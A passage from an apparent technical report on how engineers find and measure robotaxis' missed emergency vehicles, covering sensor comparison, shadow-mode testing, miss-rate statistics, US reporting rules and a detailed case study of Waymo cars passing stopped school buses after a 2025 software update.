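Reversing the ranking puts the least plausible tracks first, which helps find a model's own mistakes. The team tried this on five Lyft scenes after removing every error that the flicker rule and two other assertions had caught. Of the top ten candidates, 82% were real errors, some with confidence scores as high as 95%. In many of these errors, the object was present in every frame but changed in an unlikely way.

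To look for missed emergency vehicles, engineers could replace the human labels with the onboard detector's output and use Fixy to rank the objects that only a stronger detector found. The Fixy experiments covered cars, trucks, pedestrians and motorcycles, with no separate class for emergency vehicles. A ladder truck is much larger than most trucks, so Fixy might rank it as implausible unless engineers gave the system enough labelled fire engines to learn from.

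*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) applies related checks to a car's approach to an object. One check is for disagreement among several models. The other is for a confidence score that rises and then falls, which happened in one of the paper's cases on a rainy night. A working detector should become more confident as the object gets closer.

### When the sensors disagree

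Comparing sensors can reveal a vehicle that the camera missed in every frame. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues compared lidar and camera detections on nuScenes, using an assertion that counts lidar boxes with no matching camera box. At least one of the models was wrong in 98% of the 50 alarms they checked. The labelled frames in nuScenes were too far apart in time for the flicker rule.

The more often both sensors fail together, the fewer misses such a comparison can reveal. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran one detector on camera images and another on lidar, and recorded which detectors found each of about 400,000 labelled objects. The table gives their results for the 187,544 objects from nuScenes.

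| Objects | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% |
| Trucks | 46.5% | 2.9% | 24.2% | 26.4% |
| Within 10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% |
| 30 to 50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% |
| Beyond 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% |

The camera detector missed 50.6% of the trucks, and lidar found a little under half of those. Across all object types, lidar found 72% of the objects the camera missed within 10 metres, but only 24% beyond 50 metres. Comparing camera and lidar detections is therefore least effective at the distances where a car on a motorway needs to start braking.

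The shares in the "neither" column are probably higher than they would be in a working fleet, because the detectors were research models and an object counted as missed if the detector's box overlapped too little with the labelled one. Cao and colleagues had human labels for every object. Without labels, a fleet operator could find the cases where the detectors disagreed, but not the objects that both missed.

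When two sensors disagree, an engineer still has to find out which one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests predicting the current scene from earlier frames and comparing each sensor with the prediction. Comparing sensors helps little when the car mistakes an active emergency vehicle for an inactive one, because only the cameras show the lights. A microphone might pick up the siren, though.

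### Re-analysis with a larger model

An offline model in a data centre can be many times larger than the perception model in a car, because it doesn't have to process each frame in a fraction of a second. It can also work through a recording in both directions, using later frames that weren't available to the car at the time to interpret earlier ones.

Suppose a car first detects a parked ambulance at 30 metres. Offline software can start from the clear view at 15 metres, trace the ambulance back through earlier frames and find that it was already in view at 150 metres. The detection therefore came 120 metres late, which is about four seconds at 65 mph. This works even if the onboard model never detected the ambulance, as long as the offline software does at some point.

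Because emergency vehicles are rare, even an accurate offline model produces mostly false leads. Suppose a fleet records 1,000,000 vehicles, including 1,000 active emergency vehicles, and the onboard model misses 20 of those 1,000. An offline model that catches 95% of the misses will find 19. If it also mistakes one ordinary vehicle in 1,000 for an emergency vehicle, it will add 999 false leads. Reviewers would have to check about 54 leads for every real miss they found. Ranking the leads, as Fixy does, lets reviewers start with the most likely ones.

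A vision-language model could also serve as the offline checker. *BetterCheck* (2025) compared such models' descriptions with Waymo's human annotations and found that the models missed some road users and invented others. *BetterCheck* expected later models to do better, and the ones it tested are now old, but a fleet operator would still need to test its checker on recordings with known answers.

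If the checker shares a foundation model with the onboard software, as Waymo's "Critic" does, both might fail to recognize an unfamiliar ambulance. Engineers can estimate this risk by having people search a random sample of recordings for emergency vehicles and counting those that both models missed.

### Running a new model silently

Before an update, a company can run the new model in what Tesla calls "shadow mode", while the old one still drives the car. The car uploads a recording whenever the two models disagree about an emergency vehicle, and a person decides which was right.

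Comparing the old and new models can reveal errors in either one. If only the new model detects a fire engine, the old one may have missed it. If only the old model detects one, the new model may be failing on a case the old one handled, and the company finds out before the new model controls a car. The comparison can't find vehicles that both models miss, because the models don't disagree about them.

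Silent comparison tests perception better than planning. The old software chooses the car's path, so the new planner's decisions don't affect what happens on the road. If the new planner would have stopped 20 metres earlier, the recording cannot show how the fire crew would have reacted.

### Evidence from outside the car

Comparing recordings from different cars in the fleet can reveal missed emergency vehicles. If one robotaxi detects a stationary fire engine at a junction and another passes the same place a minute later without detecting it, an engineer should check the second recording. The second car may have missed the fire engine, or the fire engine may have left or been hidden from view. Since both cars run the same perception model, this check works best when they have different views, such as one from the side and one from behind.

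Records from the emergency services don't depend on any car's perception. Haas Alert, a Chicago company, already warns human drivers of emergency vehicles ahead through its Safety Cloud service. It has proposed that robotaxi operators use the alerts to route cars away from danger, according to Axios' *Digital emergency alerts could help reroute robotaxis* (2026). Marketplace (2025) reports that Seattle has a pilot to connect 911 dispatch data directly to robotaxis so they can avoid emergencies, with Waymo and Zoox as advisers.

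Both projects are meant to prevent bad encounters, but the same data could also help find misses. An engineer would match each alert's time and position with the cars' routes, keep the cases where a car should have had a clear view of the emergency vehicle, and check whether the car reported it as active. A live alert is especially useful if it includes whether the warning lights are on.

A dispatch record is less precise, because a crew may turn off its lights on the way or park around the corner. If the company also feeds the alerts into the car's perception system, they are no longer independent evidence of how well the cameras work, so the car should log what it detected before it received the alert.

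Responders and residents report cases that no automatic check would flag. Staff in Austin collect reports of safety incidents involving driverless cars and pass them to the operators, according to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*. By March 2026 the city had documented 230 issues of all kinds, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Other public services can also collect evidence, as school districts did when their bus cameras recorded robotaxis passing illegally.

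Such reports come mainly from places where people notice an incident and know whom to call. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts a January 2023 warning from San Francisco's transportation authority that the incidents it knew of were probably a fraction of the total. Most reports came from late at night, when few people were on the streets to see a stopped car, and many witnesses wouldn't think to call 911.

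A firefighter can report that a car blocked a fire engine, but not whether the car had detected it. Engineers have to match the report to the car's log before they can count the incident as a misclassification.

### How many encounters it takes

Once engineers have a set of encounters from independent sources, they can estimate how often the model fails. Suppose that they check 3,000 encounters and find no misses. If the true miss rate were p, the probability of seeing none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives

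p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but they can't conclude that it is zero. A single miss in the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

The calculation assumes that the checks would have caught every miss. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 1 in 500. It also assumes that the encounters are independent. If the 3,000 encounters came from 300 fire scenes, each passed by ten robotaxis that all succeeded or failed together, they would count as only about 300 independent encounters, and the limit would be 1 in 100.

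Comparing two releases takes more data. Suppose that the old release misses 0.2% of emergency vehicles and the new one 0.4%. An engineer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the releases are equally good. The number of encounters needed for each release is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.002 × 0.998 + 0.004 × 0.996) / 0.002² ≈ 11,700.

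The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 11,700 encounters per release, the old release would miss about 23 vehicles and the new one about 47. With smaller samples, chance is too likely to hide the difference. A fleet with 500 checked encounters a day would need more than three weeks to collect the sample for the new release alone.

Silent comparison needs fewer encounters because it runs both models on the same ones, so neither gets harder cases by chance. Suppose both models miss the same 0.15% of emergency vehicles, the new model alone misses another 0.25%, and the old model alone misses another 0.05%. The miss rates are again 0.4% for the new model and 0.2% for the old one, but about 5,900 shared encounters are enough, instead of 23,400 across two releases. The engineers would base the test on the roughly 18 encounters in which only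 one of the models missed the vehicle.

Improving the offline model that checks recordings for missed emergency vehicles can also make the driving software seem worse. If the old checker found 40% of the misses and the new one finds 80%, the number of known misses doubles even though the cars are no worse. To compare two software releases, engineers should run the same checker on recordings from both.

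### Watching the rate as data arrive

A company won't want to wait three weeks if a new release is clearly failing, but checking the results every day makes false alarms more likely, because each check is another opportunity to mistake random variation for a rise. If an engineer applies an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points as data accumulate, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

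Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the data. One of the oldest keeps a running score that compares two explanations. Suppose engineers know the old miss rate is 0.2% and want to detect a rise to 0.4%. Each miss is twice as likely under the higher rate, so it adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the score. Each correct detection is slightly less likely under the higher rate, so it subtracts about 0.002.

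The alarm sounds when the score reaches ln(0.80 / 0.05), or 2.77, where 0.80 is the desired chance of detection and 0.05 is the permitted chance of a false alarm. Five misses in the first 350 encounters or ten in the first 2,080 would trigger it. If the score instead falls to ln(0.20 / 0.95), or −1.56, the engineers stop and accept the lower rate. With no misses, this takes about 780 encounters.

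If the rate has risen to 0.4%, this test ends after a little under 3,000 encounters on average, while a one-sided test with a fixed sample and the same known baseline needs about 4,000. That reduction is useful, but it depends on the old rate being accurate. If the old rate was actually 0.3%, the test will raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time.

To monitor indefinitely, engineers can reset the score to zero whenever it would go negative. Such a monitor will eventually give a false alarm even if nothing changes, so they choose the threshold based on how often they'll accept one.

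The more groups a company monitors, the more false alarms it should expect. If it applies a 5% test to 50 combinations of city, weather and time of day, it should expect two or three false alarms even if nothing is wrong. It could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then detect real problems later. Delays in confirming misses also make the newest release look better than it is, for example when reports from fire departments take a month to arrive.

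### Estimating the misses nobody found

Two incomplete lists can give an estimate of the total. Suppose that a company's own checks find 40 missed emergency vehicles in a month, outside reports identify 25, and ten cases are on both lists. The internal checks therefore found ten of the 25 outside cases, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all cases, the total is 40 / 0.4, or 100. In one step,

40 × 25 / 10 = 100.

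The two lists together contain 55 different cases, so about 45 remain unknown. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check how many in a second catch are marked. The estimate here is rough because only ten cases appear on both lists. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the 95% range for the total is about 60 to 130.

The main assumption is that the two sources are independent, meaning that a case on one list is no more likely than any other case to appear on the second. This is seldom true. A robotaxi that sits in front of a fire engine for ten minutes on a busy street will probably attract both an internal review and a complaint, while a brief miss on an empty road will attract neither.

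The error can be large. Suppose there were actually 200 misses, 60 of them conspicuous. The internal checks found 30 of the conspicuous misses and ten of the rest, while outsiders found 20 of the conspicuous ones and five of the rest. Even if the two sources were independent within each group, about ten cases would be on both lists. The company would see the same three numbers as before and estimate 100 misses, half the true total.

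The estimate can also be too high. If the internal checks cover motorways and the outside reports come from city centres, the lists will overlap too little. Staff may also fail to recognise that two records describe the same incident. With only five matches instead of ten, the formula gives 200.

Engineers can reduce the problem by making a separate estimate for each group of similar cases, such as long stops on busy streets, or by adding a third source. Having people search a random sample of recordings is even better, because how conspicuous a case was doesn't affect its chance of being in the sample. But for a very rare error, the sample would have to be huge.

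### Testing whether a cluster has one cause

Before trying to explain a list of misses, engineers check what information reached the planner in each case. They remove cases in which the car detected the emergency vehicle correctly but handled it badly. They also count each vehicle once, however many frames it appears in.

Next they look for conditions that are more common among the misses than among encounters in general. Suppose 14 of 20 misses happened on rainy nights, which account for 1,000 of the fleet's 10,000 encounters. The miss rate is 1.4% on rainy nights and 0.07% at other times, so rain at night is worth investigating.

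Software can search for such patterns automatically. Cao and colleagues looked for combinations of conditions linked to failures. Among pedestrians who were far away and had few lidar points on them, 82% were missed by both detectors, 2.63 times the rate for all objects. They also found that conditions interact and that the factors behind a failure change with distance. A fair test of rain would therefore compare wet and dry encounters at similar distances.

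A search over many conditions will find some patterns by chance. If engineers test 100 conditions unrelated to the misses at a 5% significance level, about five will still look important. Engineers can guard against this by finding the pattern in one set of encounters and testing it on another.

Even a pattern that survives may have several causes. On rainy nights, wet lenses, reflections or headlight glare could all explain the misses. To separate these causes, engineers change one factor and rerun the model on the same recordings. If removing the glare from the images restores detection in 12 of the 14 cases, and equally large edits elsewhere in the images do not, glare probably caused those 12 misses, and the other two need a different explanation. Engineers can also run the previous release on the recordings to check whether an update introduced the fault.

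A fault is easiest to explain when it can be traced to one line of code. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. According to the California State Assembly, a diagnostic function could mistake a tiny rounding difference for an error in the car's position. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled three vehicles. A neural network's faults can rarely be explained this simply, because no single weight makes it miss an ambulance.

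### What US incident reports capture

Outsiders who want to check a company's figures depend largely on what it must report by law. The main federal rule is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to the manufacturers and operators it names, and covers crashes on public roads in which an ADS or Level 2 system was on at the time of the crash or in the 30 seconds before.

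A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a firefighter on foot. For a car with an automated driving system (ADS), the five-day rule also applies if a vehicle has to be towed. The company must report less serious ADS crashes the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the ADS car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved.

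NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out these requirements and estimates that they will produce about 3,700 Level 2 and 5,400 ADS crash reports a year. A company's duty to report begins when it learns of a crash from any source, including a news story or a complaint, even if its own telemetry missed the crash.

The order requires a report only when there is physical contact, though not necessarily with the automated car. If a robotaxi makes an ambulance swerve into a parked van, the robotaxi counts as involved in the crash. If the ambulance is instead stopped behind the robotaxi for five minutes, there is no federal report. A Level 2 car that scrapes a police car without causing an injury or setting off an airbag also goes unreported.

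Some commenters wanted NHTSA to collect more data. The agency declined to add near misses because of the reporting burden, and it left out total fleet mileage because it uses the reports to identify possible defects, not to compare companies. NHTSA can request mileage during an investigation, but the public can't calculate a failure rate from the crash reports without mileage or a count of encounters. Trends over time are also uncertain. NHTSA notes on its crash data page that companies sometimes classified a Level 2 system as an ADS, or the reverse, under earlier versions of the order.

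Under California rules that took effect on 28 April 2026, companies must report when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and needs a person to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. They must state in each report whether the car blocked an active emergency vehicle or interfered with an emergency scene, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once. Before then, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) learned of such stops only from social media and the news.

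The definition excludes a car that blocks an ambulance for two minutes and then drives off by itself, perhaps after advice from remote assistance. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more but eventually completed their trips, so many of those stops might not have been reportable under the new rules.

The DMV also stopped requiring disengagement reports, which recorded when a test driver had to take over. Companies now have to report a takeover only after a system failure, so they might not report one in which the driver braked because the car hadn't slowed for a fire engine. They must also report sudden hard braking by test cars on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, along with the type of object that triggered it. These reports could reveal late detections, but they aren't required for cars in commercial service.

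California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires companies in commercial service to report stoppages and mileage every quarter, with the first reports due by the end of September 2026. Since 1 July, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department may not know if a company fails to forward one.

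Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that NHTSA announced a public docket in July 2026 as part of the first update to its guidance since 2017. The docket's subjects include how driverless cars interact with emergency responders. The agency also plans to make the standing order a permanent regulation, which may give the public another chance to ask for data on near misses and mileage.

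## Waymo and stopped school buses: a fault introduced by an update

School buses, like emergency vehicles, use flashing red lights to tell other drivers what to do. In autumn 2025, a software update caused Waymo's robotaxis to drive past stopped school buses in more than one city. The case is unusually well documented because Waymo explained the cause in a recall report and cameras on the buses filmed many of the cars.

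When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a hinged stop sign called a stop arm. Drivers must stop and wait until the signals end. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a robotaxi with no safety operator came out of a side street beside a stopped bus. The robotaxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side.

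NHTSA learned of the event from a news report and opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October. Similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

### The fault in recall 25E084

Waymo designed its cars to avoid getting in the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, this feature did not make cars drive past school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new release, an encounter could go wrong in four steps:

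1. The car recognises the school bus and stops, or starts to stop.
2. The system wrongly concludes that the car is blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The planner puts getting out of the way ahead of staying stopped.
4. The car drives on while the red lights are still flashing or the stop arm is still out.

Perception worked in these encounters, since the car was yielding to the school bus before it moved. The first error was in prediction and the second in planning.

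Waymo describes the remedy as a change to the planner, so that it no longer prioritizes clearing the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo does not mention restoring the old prediction method. Correcting the planner makes sense, because the law requires a driver to wait regardless of what the bus seems about to do. But if the new predictions also cause mistakes in other situations, this change would not fix them.

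Engineers call this kind of fault a regression, meaning that something that worked in one release fails in a later one. Retraining or new code can cause regressions, and Waymo has not said which was involved here. The feature for clearing the way had been in the cars all along, so testing it alone might have found nothing wrong.

### From the first event to the recall

| Date (2025) | What happened |
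|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo sends the August release to most of its fleet |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and drives on before the stop arm retracts |
| October | Engineers analyse a rising rate of cars passing school buses and find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars in stages |
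| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to file a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E084, covering 3,067 driving systems |

Waymo's first known event has the same date as the one in Atlanta. Waymo found its event through its own monitoring and wrote that the car slowed to 5 mph, while NHTSA described a car that stopped first. These may be separate events or two accounts of the same one.

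The fix reached the last car 56 days after the first event. Waymo took 38 days to find the cause and decide to send the fix, then 18 days to distribute it.

The recall followed both the repair and an inquiry from NHTSA. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who directs the agency's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had developed a fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Eight days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall after reviewing how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

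### What the bus cameras found

The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). When a camera catches a car passing illegally, the car's registered owner, which is Waymo in the case of its robotaxis, gets a ticket in the mail. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports 19 filmed violations by Waymo's cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November.

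Atlanta's school district reported six more cases between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The Los Angeles district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented cases.

Austin and Atlanta together recorded 25 cases. In its recall report, Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. Some of the other 13 cases may have had the same cause without leading to a citation that Waymo counted. But Atlanta recorded its first case in May, three months before the August release, so the new prediction method cannot explain it.

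Waymo's monitoring and the bus cameras each have gaps. The monitoring found the event of 22 September, which never led to a citation. It can cover every car in every city, but Waymo has to recognise that a car was wrong to proceed when the car's own software had judged it right. A bus camera shows whether the stop arm was out regardless of what the car detected, but only buses fitted with a camera are covered.

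Camera evidence can also arrive late. On 20 November the district's lawyers wrote that they had learned of three more violations since 18 November. All 19 violations in their count had happened by 14 November, so they learned of those three at least four days afterward.

Neither source gives the number of buses that Waymo's cars waited for correctly. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Testing that claim would require knowing how many stopped buses robotaxis and human drivers each encountered.

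The available figures allow only a rough comparison with human drivers. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that Austin's school district had mailed more than 6,700 school bus citations since August. Waymo's 19 violations equal about 0.3% of that number, so before the fix its cars did better than the average driver only if they made up more than about 0.3% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. That share is not public.

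### Staged release, hotfix and rollback

In a staged release, a company sends new software to a small part of its fleet, watches for problems and then extends it to the rest. This limits the harm from frequent faults, but rare ones can go unnoticed in the early stages.

Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses a week and a new release fails at one in 500. If 5% of the cars run it, they meet 50 buses a week, and the chance of at least one failure in two weeks is about 18%. Once every car runs it, the fleet fails about twice a week.

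The school calendar also makes early detection harder. Waymo's release is dated one day after Austin's schools reopened, so much of any earlier road testing would have taken place during the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A company can compensate by running the new software on encounters recorded during term time, but this, like silent testing, checks perception better than planning.

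A hotfix is an urgent change that a company releases outside its normal schedule. Waymo tested its hotfix and then released it in stages too. This is sensible because a hurried change can introduce a new fault, but it leaves some cars with the old fault for longer.

On 5 November, the day the rollout began, Waymo wrote to the Austin district that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that five violations had happened since that letter and that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". All five happened by 14 November, while some cars still had the old software, so they did not show that the fix had failed.

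The five violations came unusually fast. The cameras had caught 14 in the 11 weeks before the letter. At that pace, about two would be expected in ten days without a fix. The excess may be chance, or Waymo's cars may have been driving more in Austin. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the five violations involved cars that had received the hotfix.

The third option is a rollback, which returns cars to an earlier software version. In October 2021, drivers reported false collision warnings and unexpected braking soon after Tesla released version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving Beta. Tesla rolled cars back to version 10.2 within about a day, then sent out a corrected version and filed a recall of nearly 12,000 cars.

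A rollback suited Tesla's fault because the fault appeared in ordinary driving, each car had a human driver to notice it, and the previous version was only weeks old. Waymo's fault appeared only around certain vehicles, sometimes in cars with nobody inside. By the time Waymo's engineers understood the cause, the August release was about two months old, and rolling back would have undone every other improvement made since. Waymo does not mention a rollback in its recall report.

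### Violations after the fix

On 20 November the Austin district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon, about a third of the day, until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, told CNN that Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and had "respectfully declined to stop operating", according to Wilkins in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*.

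Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo, in announcing the recall, said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. That position was reasonable on 20 November, when every violation the district had listed dated from before the rollout ended.

It was harder to defend after 1 December, when a robotaxi with the fix passed a bus that was loading students. The bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

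In early December, Waymo and the district then tested two Waymo cars for four hours in a car park provided by the district, with seven of its buses from different manufacturers. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told Ekbatani that "another two or three violations" followed. A car park is a good place to check whether a car recognises different buses, but a fault in predicting how traffic will move may appear only among moving traffic.

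Particle's *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* lists further violations on 11, 12 and 19 December and 12 January 2026, which brought the district's total to 24. In one December video, a car slowed but did not fully stop while an adult and a child crossed.

Violations may have become less frequent after the fix, but there were too few to be sure. Austin recorded about 1.5 a week between the start of school and 14 November, then five in the eight weeks from 17 November to 12 January, or about one a week excluding roughly three weeks of holidays. If the true rate had not changed, a drop at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

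### The remote assistant's answer on 12 January

The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, opened an investigation (case HWY26FH007) in January 2026. Peña responded that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that he was confident Waymo's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

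The NTSB's preliminary findings on the violation of 12 January point to a different cause from the one in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a school bus stopped in the westbound lanes of an undivided road in Austin on a clear, dry morning, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

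The car then sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, including one that had been following the robotaxi, but nobody crashed.

The car had detected enough to stop and send the agent the right question. Its perception system apparently could not determine whether the signals were active, but the decisive error was the agent's answer, which the planner then accepted. The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". A poor video image, a delay or haste could each account for it, and each would need a different remedy.

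To address this failure, Waymo could require a second person to confirm that the signals are off, or keep the car stopped when its estimate conflicts with the agent's answer. Either change would make some cars wait longer at buses whose signals are off. Changing the planner's rule about blocking priority vehicles would not prevent the failure.

Nearly six weeks before the event, NHTSA had told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

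The NTSB is also examining a violation on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and another on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. It has not yet determined a probable cause for any of them. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

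### One symptom, several causes

A violation looks much the same on a bus camera whether the car's software determined that it was in the way or a remote assistant in Michigan gave the car a wrong answer. The hotfix addressed one cause of the violation, and the evidence suggests there were others.

| What happened | Where the fault lay | Would the hotfix prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The car stopped, then concluded that it was blocking a priority vehicle | Prediction and planning | Yes, if it works as Waymo describes |
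| The car stopped and asked, and a remote agent wrongly said that the signals were off | Remote assistance, after uncertainty in perception | No |
| The car slowed for the bus but never fully stopped (Austin, December 2025) | Not known | Not known |
| The car passed a bus before the August release existed (Atlanta, May 2025) | Not known | Probably not |

Suppose a fleet has ten violations a month, of which six come from the first cause, two from remote assistance and two from misread lights. A perfect repair of the first cause leaves four. If the company then doubles its driving, the total rises to eight, and the repair seems to have achieved almost nothing. The company would see that the repair had fully worked if it counted violations from the first cause separately.

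Engineers therefore need to sort violations by cause before judging a repair, and measure them against the number of buses the fleet met.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed PE25013 and opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. It wrote that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date of 17 November 2025, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and investigate what caused the later incidents.

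That majority does not match the publicly known cases. Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 violations before the remedy date, and reports from Austin and the NTSB identify only seven after it. NHTSA must either know of many unpublicised later incidents or have left out many of the earlier ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency lists eight citations from Austin but treats the total as confidential.

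The incident rate could have fallen sharply even if most of the incidents came after the hotfix. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the hotfix reached every car, while nearly a year passed between the end of the rollout and the query. But if the count is right, the remedy did not stop the cars from passing school buses.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If that is correct, it is good evidence of progress, because at the autumn 2025 pace Austin's cameras would have caught about 30 violations in the roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November.

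Still, a car can pass a bus without receiving a citation, as happened in Waymo's first known event. The improvement would also be weak evidence that the November 2025 hotfix worked, because violations continued for four months after it. Later changes to the software or to remote assistance probably caused much of the improvement, and Waymo has not said publicly which ones mattered.

The outcome of the query may depend on how NHTSA defines the defect. In the recall, Waymo defined it as a car moving because its software classifies it as blocking a priority vehicle. NHTSA's information request covered far more behaviour, including passing a school bus at any time while its stop arm is out. Waymo could therefore have fully repaired the defect described in the recall without fixing everything NHTSA is investigating.

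If NHTSA finds the remedy inadequate, it can press for a new or wider recall. Waymo supports further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to driving software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

To check the remedy properly, investigators would compare violations per stopped bus before the August release, during the fault and after the hotfix, with enough encounters in each period to rule out chance. In December 2025, NHTSA requested most of the necessary data, including how many stopped school buses each car had met and which software version was running in each incident. It also requested video synchronised with the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users, which would help investigators tell whether each failure was in perception, prediction or planning.

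## Robotaxis at emergency scenes in 2026: smoke, blocked ambulances and police hand signals

On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "recent, disturbing trend". He said their cars were driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026).

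Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", safety engineers' term for when a system works as designed but the design falls short in some situation. He added that developers can't excuse the failures as "edge cases", because emergency scenes are not rare. When NHTSA opened its investigation of Autopilot in 2021, it held the driver mainly responsible for detecting obstacles, but a driverless car has no one at the wheel to notice a fire engine that the software misses.

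The letter mentions "multiple instances" but gives no count and names no companies, places or dates. Some of the evidence NHTSA had by then is public. Emergency officials from San Francisco and Austin had complained to the agency at a private meeting in the spring, and *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) links the letter to those complaints. Zoox had also told the agency on 25 June that one of its cars had driven into a smoky fire scene.

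NHTSA promised to meet developers by the end of July to hear their solutions, and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against those that did not address serious problems. Popa's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (2026) points out that the agency specified no penalties. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) notes that the same administration was loosening federal rules to speed up deployment.

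Two recalls are the most concrete evidence of what companies had committed to change by December 2026. Zoox updated its software to handle smoke better, and Waymo updated its own to follow hand signals better. Zoox's safety committee decided on its recall the day before the letter, after talks with NHTSA that began in late June, so the letter did not prompt it. Waymo's recall resulted partly from talks with the agency about manual traffic control, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

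Morrison's list combines different kinds of failure. A car may drive into a fire scene because it didn't detect the scene, but it may also block an ambulance that it did detect. Three incidents from the months before the letter show the difference.

### The blocked ambulance in Austin

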